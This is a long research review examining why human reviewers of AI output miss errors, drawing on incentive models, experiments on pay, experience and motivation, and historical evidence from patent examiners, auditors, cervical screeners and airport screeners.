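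The idea that people adjust their effort has somewhat better support. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people tried less hard when they saw a confident AI prediction. It also found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, so real checkers don't calculate as accurately as those in the model. Mistaken beliefs can matter a great deal, since the capable worker with stakes of 8 and 6 would stop checking if she wrongly believed that the AI was right more than about 94 percent of the time.

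### Low status and the fear of blame

Huang and colleagues do not discuss status. Treating low status as a smaller personal stake is an interpretation of their model, but it is plausible for b, because a rater whose good work nobody notices gains little when the final answer is right. If low status reduces her stake, she will check less than a respected colleague with the same skill and time.

The loss, ℓ, may instead be larger for low-status workers. A junior reviewer who gains 1 from success and loses 13 from failure has the same total stake as the worker who gains 8 and loses 6, so she checks just as hard. Low-status workers can be easy to blame, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone", and dismissal hurts most when someone has few other job options. Some of them may check very carefully because they are frightened.

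But fear improves checking only if reviewers are blamed for missing errors. If the employer traces only one missed error in ten to the reviewer, her expected loss falls from 13 to 1.3. Her total stake is then 2.3, less than the 2.5 burden of redoing the task, so she is better off not catching the error. Employers may also threaten to dismiss slow workers, as one worker on Google's rating projects recalled. If that threat doubles the burden of each unit of checking, a reviewer with a total stake of 14 does best to cut her effort from 0.68 to 0.34.

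The frightened reviewer also has a good reason to leave, because even at her best effort she expects to lose about 3 on every task unless a fixed wage covers the loss. An employer can take only so much from her. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume "limited liability", meaning that a worker's pay can't fall below zero. A contractor on $15 an hour can lose her job over a missed error, but she can't compensate a client for a failed product.

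Low status could also reduce effort by leaving the worker with less authority. Suppose she has stakes of 8 and 6, but a manager overrules half of her corrections. Finding an error is then worth half as much to her, so her best effort again falls to 0.34. Success drops to about 70 percent, partly because she checks less carefully and partly because the manager rejects half of the corrections she makes.

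A time limit has a more uneven effect. If the capable checker in the example can spend at most 0.6 on the task, she still achieves about 79 percent. A poor verifier who would rather do the task by hand no longer has time to, and submits the AI's answer instead.

### Why an employer may buy too little checking

Employers usually have more at stake than their reviewers, so we might expect them to pay for proper checking. In the example by Huang and colleagues, the employer gains 14 from success, loses 12 from failure and bears 30 percent of the worker's effort cost. The task is worth 8.5 to the employer if the worker checks the AI's answer with an effort of 0.68, 6.75 if she does the task by hand, and 4.9 if she passes on the AI's answer unread.

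The employer could offer the worker with stakes of 4 and 1 a bonus for each success. A bonus of 9 would raise her total stake to 14, but it would cost about 7.2 per task on average and benefit the employer by only 3.6. The most profitable bonus is about 1.5, which raises her success rate from 65 to about 71 percent, still below the 75 percent she achieves without the AI. The employer would do better to forbid the AI, if it could enforce the ban. Other numbers would give other results, but even an employer who thinks highly of checkers could find it sensible to pay for very little checking.

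This becomes harder as AI improves. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work, the pay needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. With a simple bonus for each correct answer, it grows at least in proportion to one divided by the error rate. In the worked example, the total stake needed for any checking at all is about 5 when the AI is wrong 35 percent of the time, 17 when it is wrong 5 percent of the time, and 70 when it is wrong 1 percent of the time. (Planted errors can avoid the problem, because they give the checker something to find however good the AI is.)

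Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who first described this paradox. It notes that rational leaders may rely entirely on AI and accept occasional failures. That isn't always a bad choice, because an unchecked AI that is right 99 percent of the time does much better than the 80 percent in the worked example, unless its rare errors are disastrous.

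Employers have to pay for results because they can't easily observe careful work. A reviewer who spent two hours on a report and one who scrolled through it both send back an approved document. *The Incentive Reset* (Fahn and Gong, 2026) describes a consulting analyst whose market report used to take days of visible research. With AI she can produce a passable version in an afternoon, so meeting her target no longer shows whether she worked hard.

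In Fahn and colleagues' model, careful work always succeeds, while coasting succeeds with probability q. To make care worthwhile, the firm must pay the worker, for each success, at least the extra cost of care divided by 1 − q. Suppose care costs the worker 10, coasting costs 6 and coasting succeeds 80 percent of the time. The firm must then pay at least 4/0.2 = 20 per success. If AI cuts the cost of care to 9 and the cost of coasting to 3, the required pay rises to 6/0.2 = 30, even though both kinds of work have become easier.

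If a success is worth 100 to the firm and the worker has no better offer, the firm made 80 from careful work before AI but would make only 70 now. It can make 77 by paying the worker just enough to coast, so it does. AI has therefore reduced the firm's profit from 80 to 77, and the worker's pay beyond what compensates her for her effort from 10 to zero. Fahn and colleagues explain that firms can be unable to avoid this loss because employees use chatbots whether or not the firm wants them to. They expect firms to settle for coasting mostly where workers have poor alternatives, as many data raters do.

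Fahn and Li point out that firms judge people on visible deliverables such as documents and slides, while checking is slow and largely invisible, so it is "systematically underprovided". *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) traces this problem to earlier economic work by Bengt Holmström, Paul Milgrom and George Baker on how imperfect performance measures distort effort. A manager who counts finished reports will get more reports, but people may make time for them by checking less. Fahn and Li add that an automatic first check can reduce human scrutiny further, because people believe the system has already checked the work.

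The consequences of skipping a check also arrive late. The Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation lists rework, client complaints and failed audits among them. The invented citations in Deloitte Australia's report were discovered only after the government had received it. By the time such an error surfaces, the manager who saved time on review may have collected a bonus or changed jobs. According to MIT Sloan, competition adds to the temptation by pushing some companies to deploy systems before people have fully checked them.

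None of these reasons depends on what anyone thinks of checkers, which weakens the case that low regard is the cause. Low regard could still add to the problem if it leads managers to underestimate what missed errors cost them. If employers skimp on checking only because the effort is hard to see and the costs of errors arrive late, they should start paying for more of it once an error becomes visible and expensive, as Amazon seems to have done after its outages. Employers who look down on the work might instead blame the reviewer and change nothing.

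## Experiments on pay, experience and motivation in checking

In the model by Huang and colleagues, a worker checks more carefully if she has more at stake or is better at finding errors. Experiments with planted errors can test these predictions.

### Pay

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a bonus on 2,784 US residents recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and had to decide whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, copying the kinds of mistake that language models make with such tables. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong, which made no difference to later performance. The results come from the other seven, four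 of which were wrong.

Every participant earned £1.95. Just before starting, half of them learned that the most accurate 10 percent would get a £0.75 bonus. The bonus offer didn't improve accuracy or meaningfully change how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

One explanation Beck and colleagues suggest is that people may already have been doing their best, held back more by the difficulty of the task than by a lack of motivation. Another is that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Its size seems a serious problem, since an average participant could expect only 7.5 pence from it, about 4 percent of the basic fee. It also rewarded people for beating others, so someone who expected to finish in the middle had no reason to try harder. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about what would happen if an employer paid for every error found.

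The errors people missed suggest that difficulty mattered too. Participants caught 82 percent of errors such as confused digits, and about 77 percent of errors where the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 percent of the errors that required an understanding of the rules for what counts as a valid figure. These rules appeared at the bottom of every screen, so a larger bonus might have led some people to read them more carefully. But they couldn't have gained much knowledge of emissions accounting that way.

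Extra work had a clearer effect than extra money. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they let more errors through than those who only had to click "incorrect". But they rejected fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68 percent, compared with 66 percent). Beck and colleagues recommend that one group judge the suggestions and another correct them. This could help in an office where a reviewer who rejects a report has to rewrite it herself.

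The effect of the time people took is harder to interpret because the researchers didn't randomise it, and some people may have been slow because they were careful and others because they were confused. On its own, time had almost no correlation with accuracy. In a regression that also accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, slower participants were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though they also rejected more correct ones.

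Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. Before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed an apparently unconnected survey about AI and automation. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. But suspicion was an advantage in this experiment because four of the seven suggestions were wrong. Someone who rejected all seven without looking would have scored 57 percent, compared with 43 percent for accepting them all. If an AI makes one mistake in 50 answers, a suspicious checker might mostly raise false alarms.

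Earlier experiments on crowdwork, small online tasks that anyone can sign up for, also give little reason to think higher pay reliably improves accuracy. In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts reported that workers who were paid more to sort images and solve word puzzles completed more tasks but did them no better. Beck and colleagues cite later studies in which higher fixed payments did not consistently improve label quality. The results for bonuses conflict. Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues found in 2015 that bonuses improved proofreading, and argued that they work only for tasks where people can do better by trying harder. This suggests that bonuses could help checkers who miss errors through haste, but not those who lack the knowledge to recognise them.

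These experiments probably understate the importance of pay in one respect, because they usually vary what people earn after they have signed up, whereas a real employer's wages affect who applies and who stays. A company that advertises $100 an hour might get better checkers than one that advertises $15, even if neither group would work harder if paid more.

### Experience

The best-known experiment on experience is Dratsch, Chen and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggested grades they saw came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

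*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the results by readers' experience. When the AI's suggestion was right, all three experience groups graded about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers graded 19.8 percent correctly, moderately experienced readers 24.8 percent and very experienced readers 45.5 percent. Experience helped a great deal, but the very experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong.

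Sánchez points out that nobody's treatment depended on the answers and that the AI was wrong far more often than real systems are. The experiment shows that AI can mislead radiologists, but not that it makes them worse overall. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent.

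Several newer studies compare people with different amounts of experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) asked nine radiologists to check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI tool and once without. In half of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm. Trainees were certain that 63 percent of these features were harmless when they worked without the AI, but only 23 percent when they worked with it. The three very experienced readers were certain about 63 percent both with and without the AI.

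*AI Knows Best?* (2025) is more relevant to what happens when a company gives specialist work to crowdworkers. It compared trained tutors with crowdworkers from Prolific on decisions about teaching. When the AI's label was wrong and came without an explanation, the crowdworkers gave the wrong answer 75.5 percent of the time and the tutors 66 percent. Without the AI's help, the two groups did not differ significantly. So the tutors' training seems to have helped them mainly by making them less willing to follow bad advice.

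Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied 36 people who supervised an AI agent as it wrote short programs. Some of the programs contained a "silent defect", an error that the automatic checks did not reveal. People who described themselves as advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of these defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and beginners 17 percent. Frequent use of AI agents had no significant association with success, so programming skill appears to have mattered more than familiarity with the tool.

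The table presents all results so that a higher figure means a better checker. The rows shouldn't be compared, because the tasks and mistakes differed.

| Study | What the figure measures | Least experienced or trained | Most experienced or trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct grades when the AI's suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Harmless features that readers were certain were harmless, despite the AI's warning | 23% | 63% |
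| *AI Knows Best?* | Correct answers when the AI's label was wrong | 24.5% | 34% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects fixed | 17% | 57% |

The groups were small, with three readers at each level in Kim and colleagues' study, and six beginners and seven advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, each with two silent defects to find. But the studies' results all go in the same direction, as do those of *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, which tested medical students and primary care doctors on ear infections. It summarises automation bias as a ratio, with a value above 1 meaning that the AI tended to mislead people. The ratio was 1.4 for students and fell steadily to 0.9 for doctors with at least 11 years' experience. The experienced doctors were also less likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, so they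 weren't simply ignoring it.

This supports the argument's third step if organisations do give checking to novices. But novices with AI don't always do worse than experts without it. In the aneurysm study, trainees found 69 percent of the aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it, while the very experienced readers found 94 percent without it. The trainees with AI also raised more false alarms. They correctly cleared 66 percent of the patients who had no aneurysm, compared with 88 percent for the very experienced readers without AI. A hospital that cared mostly about not missing aneurysms might accept the extra false alarms.

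This would be a bad trade-off if the AI itself missed aneurysms. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. The sample was small and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the result suggests that people may treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong.

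A short course may not replace years of practice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them advice with planted errors. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course might have helped somewhat.

Experience may also fade if people stop using it. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI. In the three months after, they found growths in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI. Differences in patients or season might explain part of the fall, because the researchers compared two periods rather than assigning AI use at random.

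These results are not clear evidence about status, because experienced doctors usually know more than trainees and also have higher rank and more practice at disagreeing with people. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm study said that if the AI found something, they would feel obliged for legal reasons to recommend a follow-up, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. Another said that the AI's findings unsettle the doctors who send patients for scans, so radiologists have to justify disagreeing with it. A junior doctor may find that harder, regardless of how well she reads the scan.

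*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found something similar among trainees who read breast images. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, trainees changed their treatment recommendation to match it in 19.4 percent of the cases where they had graded the image correctly. They could evidently see what was in the image, so better training in reading images might not have helped. They may have lacked confidence or thought the AI had information about the patient's risk that the image didn't show.

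### Motivation

People might also check less carefully because reviewing a machine's work seems pointless. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work, task meaning and effort decline* (2026) summarises a test of part of this idea by Milena Nikolova and colleagues, who surveyed nationally representative samples of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. All participants rated the same three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Half were told that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half that AI marketing software had. Participants rated how meaningful the task was before and after seeing the slogans, and could then propose one of their own.

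The AI label reduced the task's meaning by 0.07 standard deviations, a very small effect. It also reduced the share of people who proposed a slogan by 3.4 percentage points. Only 26 percent of participants proposed one, so this was a relative fall of about 13 percent.

Nikolova and colleagues did not measure error detection. The slogans contained no planted mistakes, and proposing a new slogan is production rather than checking. Reviewers may read AI work less carefully if they find it less meaningful, but participants also judged the slogans less creative and less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, and reviewers who expect bad work may read it more carefully. The sceptics in *Bias in the Loop* caught more errors, although they differed from the other participants in ways that the researchers did not control.

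Chandler and Kapelner (2013), in *Breaking monotony with meaning*, studied work closer to that of AI raters. They hired people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to label medical images. Pacific Standard's *Making (Cheap, Monotonous) Online Work More Meaningful* gives the sample as 1,318 workers in the United States and 1,153 in India. Everyone had the same task, but Chandler and Kapelner told one group that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers. They gave the other two groups no explanation, and told one of these that nobody would keep their work.

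The workers who thought they were helping medical research labelled more images than those who got no explanation, but no more accurately. The workers who thought their work would be thrown away labelled as many images as those who got no explanation, but less accurately.

This suggests that telling annotators their work is important won't by itself make them more accurate, but an employer may make them less accurate by giving them the impression that nobody uses their work. That is a real risk in AI rating, where people may never learn what happened to the ratings they gave.

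The result has another possible explanation. Someone who thinks nobody will keep her labels also has no reason to fear that a client will reject them. She may be careless because she faces no penalty, rather than because the work feels meaningless. The experiment doesn't separate these two motives. It also concerns labelling from scratch, and people might react differently when correcting an AI's labels.

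### Errors that are hard for anyone to find

Checkers also miss errors for reasons that have little to do with their rank or pay. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, each participant completed six programming tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a silent defect. Although the researchers warned everyone that the automatic checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed just 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the study has results.

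In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory test. But they considered a risk specific to the task in only 40 cases, and produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35. They recognised what the evidence meant in 30 of those cases and fixed the defect in 26, and they fixed two more defects by different routes. More defects were left unfixed because people tested the wrong thing than because they did no extra checking.

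A billing task shows how this can happen. The agent's code was supposed to calculate what a customer owed after charges, refunds and cancellations, but it ignored refunds. Rerunning the example in the instructions would not reveal the error, and neither would a sensible test with a cancelled charge. To find it, a participant had to either enter a charge and a refund of the same amount and notice that the balance wasn't zero, or spot the mistake by reading the code.

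Participants fixed the billing defect 75 percent of the time but the one in a task called "Conflicts" only 8 percent of the time. This 67-point gap is larger than the 40-point gap between beginners and advanced programmers. A manager who compared two reviewers by how many errors they caught could easily reward the one who had been given easier errors.

People also usually didn't know when they had failed. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a silent defect in the code, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A company that asks reviewers to report anything they are unsure about would not hear about most of these defects.

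Participants improved after seeing how their first three programs had performed, fixing 28 percent of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51 percent in the second. Practice may explain some of this, but feedback probably helped, and many raters and reviewers rarely find out what they missed. Seeing an obvious failure may help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a program that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they saw one correct program in between. The second group had only six people, so this needs a larger test.

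Microsoft researchers found a related problem with agents that browse the web. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm who were somewhat familiar with AI agents. In one task, participants asked an agent whether a family of four would save money by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer.

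The agent kept a record of its actions, but participants found it long and repetitive. With a shorter summary, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps had seemed reasonable. But steps can seem reasonable even when one contains a mistake, such as assuming that the family doesn't live in Washington State and so can't get the residents' price.

The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took about 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 seconds using the old interface. Overall accuracy was 77 percent, compared with 73 percent, a difference too small to mean much with 12 participants. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 using the old interface. Green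 ticks in the new interface may have reassured them, though some marked requirements that the agent had only judged to be met.

Experts have trouble with AI errors in other fields too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a group of AI agents' assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. They caught 51 percent of the false positives, where the AI had reported something that wasn't there, but only 40 percent of the false negatives, where it had overlooked something. This is what we'd expect if checking a claim is easier than noticing that one is missing.

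In these studies, researchers used short tasks and chose errors that people could plausibly miss, so the detection rates don't show how many errors professionals miss at work. But similar habits exist outside the laboratory. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found that professional developers, who have difficulty reviewing agent-written code, sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. The same shortcut failed in the study of silent defects. Higher pay or a better job title might encourage a developer to look further, but she would still have to work out what the tests didn't cover.

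### The missing experiment on status

I found no experiment that changes a checker's status while keeping pay, skill, time and authority the same. The closest, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), changed the apparent status of the person whose work was reviewed. In it, 447 Microsoft engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly labelled the author of each piece as a junior or a very senior engineer, and as having used AI or not.

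Reviewers thought the same code was of lower quality, harder to read and less secure when it seemed to come from a junior engineer. The AI label made no detectable difference, perhaps because nearly all the reviewers used AI to write code themselves. The junior label didn't change how many comments reviewers wrote, so there is no sign that it made them examine the code more closely. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the published analysis counts comments, not the bugs reviewers found.

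A company could run the missing experiment by recruiting programmers with similar test scores and randomly assigning them to two versions of a reviewing job. Both groups would have the same pay, hours and workload, and the code they reviewed would contain the same planted errors. In one version, the company would introduce the reviewers to their colleagues as experts and name them in the release notes beside the people who wrote the code. In the other, it would describe reviewing as routine support work and name only the people who wrote the code. It would promise everyone in advance that the results would not affect their pay or promotion, because the respected reviewers might otherwise work harder to advance their careers.

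The main results would be each group's detection rate and the number of correct changes it rejected. The company would also have to ask the authors how much they respected the reviewers. If the authors' opinions hadn't changed, we could conclude from equal detection rates only that the introductions had failed. The experiment should last for weeks, since a flattering title that a stranger gives someone for an hour may have no effect.

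Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. If individual detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the company would need about 250 reviewers in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between the groups. For a difference of 10 points, it would need about 63 in each.

The same reviewers could help to separate the effects of status from those of authority. The company could let a random half of each group block a change and the other half only recommend blocking it. If reviewers with the power to block caught more errors whether or not their colleagues admired them, it would make more sense to give checkers authority than to improve their image. Low regard would itself weaken checking if admired reviewers caught more errors with or without that power.

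Random assignment would not show whether low status discourages good people from becoming checkers or staying in the job. To study that, a company could advertise the same job at the same pay with two different descriptions, one prestigious and one plain, then test all the applicants on the same set of planted errors. Skilled software testers already tend to leave for jobs with better prospects, so low status might affect who does the checking more than how hard they try.

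## What happened in other occupations built on checking

Most experiments on checking last hours or weeks, but people in some occupations have checked others' work for decades while their pay, deadlines or ranks varied. Patent examiners, auditors, cancer screeners, airport screeners and peer reviewers have all left useful records. Status did not vary alone in any of these cases, but some separate conditions that usually go together, such as seniority and time.

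### Patent examiners

A patent examiner decides whether an invention is new and inventive enough to deserve a patent. She searches earlier patents and publications ("prior art"), then writes to the applicant accepting or rejecting each claim. US law presumes that applications are valid, so an examiner who can't explain what is wrong with one has to grant it. Examiners spend an average of 19 hours on all of this per application, according to Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*

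When US patent examiners are promoted, they get higher rank and better pay but less time for each application. The Patent Office expects senior examiners to work faster, and each step up the federal pay scale cuts the hours allowed for the same application by roughly 10 to 15 percent.

Frakes and Wasserman studied more than a million applications that about 9,000 patent examiners decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group. The study also compared examiners with themselves at earlier grades, so the results don't depend on whether lenient examiners are promoted more often.

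| Grade | Hours for an AI application | Hours for a compound-tool application | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 | Same, allowing for years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 points | 2.6 points |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
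| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Across all grades, the office granted 68 percent of applications, so even the smaller estimate of 10.3 points is a large change.

Within a grade, examiners' grant rates eventually fell. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's grant rate was over 5 percentage points lower than when she reached that grade. Examiners apparently learn how to build a good rejection, then lose some of the time they need for it when they are promoted. Salaries also rise with experience within a grade, from $128,941 at step 5 of GS-14 to $147,900 at step 10. If higher pay made examiners lenient, grant rates should have risen during those years too.

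Two other results suggest that the higher grant rate reflected worse checking, which the rate alone can't show. Obviousness is the most time-consuming objection to make, because the examiner may have to piece the invention together from several documents. Its share of rejections fell by 5 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14. The second result comes from 172,103 US patents whose owners also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed in both places than those granted by GS-7 examiners. Foreign decisions are an imperfect measure of error, though, and nobody knows how many of the extra patents were invalid.

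Lighter supervision could also explain the pattern, since examiners gain the right to sign decisions alone at the top two steps. Frakes and Wasserman think time is the better explanation, because grant rates also rose after earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision, and because an examiner who was shirking would have little reason to cut back mainly on obviousness rejections. But they accept that supervisors may informally relax as an examiner rises. In a comment to the Patent Office, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) cautioned that the effects of promotion and experience are very hard to separate, especially at low grades, where examiners stay briefly.

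They estimate that if all examiners had as many hours as those at GS-7, the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019) reports their later estimate that doubling examination time would cut the grant rate by 19 percentage points.

This is the best evidence from the five occupations that time matters separately from rank. It doesn't show that rank is useless, because no examiner was promoted and kept her old hours. The legal presumption probably matters too. A reviewer of AI reports is in a similar position if she must justify a rejection but can approve with a click, so a shorter deadline would tend to make her approve more.

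### Auditors

Auditors at different offices of the same firm do similar work for different salaries. In *Audit Personnel Salaries And Audit Quality*, Hoopes, Merkley and colleagues (2018) compared the pay of associates, seniors and managers across offices of the Big Four, the largest accounting firms, from 2004 to 2013. Offices that paid less had a higher percentage of clients with restatements, which are corrections to accounts a company has already published.

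This is consistent with the experiments in which bonuses didn't make online workers more accurate, because salaries also affect who does the work. An office that pays badly may lose its best associates just as they become good at finding errors.

Hoopes and colleagues also found lower audit quality where auditors earned less relative to people in the firm's other lines of service. This finding is closer to the status argument than their main result is, because relative pay may show which work a firm values. But if consultants earn much more, a talented auditor might feel undervalued, or she might just move to consulting for the money. It is similarly unclear whether software testers who leave for programming do so for status or pay.

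The salary figures came from work visa applications in US Department of Labor records, according to CFO, a publication for finance executives. The visa programme bars firms from offering foreign staff less than they offer American graduates, so the researchers consider the figures a reasonable guide to what all new hires at an office earned. They left out smaller firms, which hire foreign staff less consistently, so the result may not hold there.

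Restatements also count only the errors that someone later discovered, and an office may have many restatements because its clients keep messy books. Pay did not vary independently of employers' other practices, and an office that pays badly may also spend less on hours and training. So the study links pay to quality but does not show that a raise would reduce errors.

### Cervical cancer screening

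In a Pap test, a doctor or nurse collects cells from the cervix, and a technician called a cytotechnologist examines them under a microscope. She may have to find a few abnormal cells among thousands of normal ones. The test has been very valuable despite its errors. The CDC, the US public health agency, reports that deaths from invasive cervical cancer have fallen by 70 percent since George Papanicolaou and Herbert Traut first described the technique in 1941.

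In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal exposed laboratories that were checking Pap smears badly. Paxton (2010), in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, quotes a headline about "cut-rate Pap mills" whose screeners had an "incentive to rush". Some were paid by the slide, so they earned less if they spent longer on each one. According to a history in the US Federal Register (2009), the reporting also criticised heavy workloads, missing quality controls and poorly educated staff. After a public outcry, Congress held hearings in the spring of 1988 and passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments that year.

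We can't tell how much piece rates contributed to the missed cancers, though they look like an obvious cause, because the mills had several faults at once. Some errors also occurred before a slide reached the laboratory. If a doctor collects no abnormal cells, the technician won't find any, regardless of skill or time. The Journal's follow-up in December blamed careless doctors for part of the test's high failure rate.

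The reforms changed several things at once too. Federal rules now limit a screener to 100 slides in a day of at least eight hours, which allows an average of 4 minutes 48 seconds per slide. Laboratories must set a personal limit for each screener and reassess it at least every six months. They must also recheck at least 10 percent of the cases that screeners call negative. When a patient turns out to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory must recheck her negative slides from the previous five years.

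A 10 percent recheck is less informative than it sounds because abnormal slides are rare. Suppose a technician examines 10,000 slides in a year, 100 of them abnormal, and finds 80 of the 100. She has called 9,920 slides negative, including the 20 abnormal ones she missed. A random recheck of a tenth of these would uncover about two of her misses, even if the second reader made no mistakes. For a better colleague who missed only ten, it would uncover about one. The laboratory couldn't confidently tell the two technicians apart after a year. Rechecking high-risk patients more often and the five-year review both help because they concentrate on slides where a miss is more likely.

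It is much harder to establish whether the cap reduced missed cancers than what it requires. The overall fall in deaths doesn't show that it did, since much of the fall came before 1988 and treatment also changed. In its *Workload Recommendation On Automated Pap Test Screening* (2012), the American Society for Cytotechnology called the cap of 100 slides a day too high for automated screening, suggested that 70 might be more appropriate, and asked for a comprehensive study. It also recommended no more than seven hours of screening a day, which would allow six minutes for each of 70 slides.

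By then, semi-automated devices had complicated the cap. They scan a slide and direct the technician to the places most likely to contain abnormal cells, so regulators had to decide how much of a full examination this counted as. *Automated Cytology Workload* (Gill, 2012) gives the limits at that time as 100 slides a day by hand and 170 or 200 for machine-imaged slides. Gill, an independent consultant, thought almost any lower limit would be an improvement but that changing the numbers alone would not be enough. Paxton describes how the limit began to be "bent" in federal regulations and in laboratories, until the Food and Drug Administration clarified part of it in 2010.

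New York's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), has proposed a stricter limit of 80 gynecologic slides in 24 hours. It would apply to pathologists as well as technicians when they are the first to examine a slide. Including pathologists makes sense if the problem is fatigue or haste, because they can tire or rush too.

Repeated screening also makes up for some misses. Cervical abnormalities usually take years to become cancer, so a patient who comes back has another chance of a correct result. If each test misses 20 percent of abnormalities and the misses are independent, both tests miss only 4 percent. An abnormality that is hard to see once may be hard to see again, so the real benefit is probably smaller. Still, the argument's fourth step, that nothing makes up for worse checking, is weaker for Pap tests than for a consultant's report that a client reads once and acts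 on.

### Airport screeners

Before 2001, American airlines hired private companies to screen passengers and bags. The work paid little, and annual turnover at large airports could exceed 100 percent. After September 11, Congress gave the work to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), and pay and retention improved. If poor wages and inexperience had been the main reasons screeners missed things, detection should have become good.

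But covert tests found that airport screening was still terrible. In 2015 ABC News reported that Homeland Security testers posing as passengers had beaten the checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. One of them set off a metal detector, but the pat-down that followed missed the fake explosive taped to his back. The machine had worked, and the screener knew that something needed explaining. The acting director of the Transportation Security Administration lost his job.

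John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, called the results of covert tests at eight airports "disappointing and troubling" (The Washington Times, 2015). The investigators blamed technology and the Transportation Security Administration's procedures as well as human error. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source who said that the failure rate in a new round of tests was "in the ballpark" of 80 percent.

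These results are strong evidence that pay alone does not secure detection. The government had improved pay and retention, and the screeners had more authority than most checkers because they could stop any passenger or bag. They still missed most of what the testers carried. Better pay doesn't help a screener see an explosive that the scanner doesn't show, and a well-paid screener may follow a bad procedure as faithfully as a poorly paid one.

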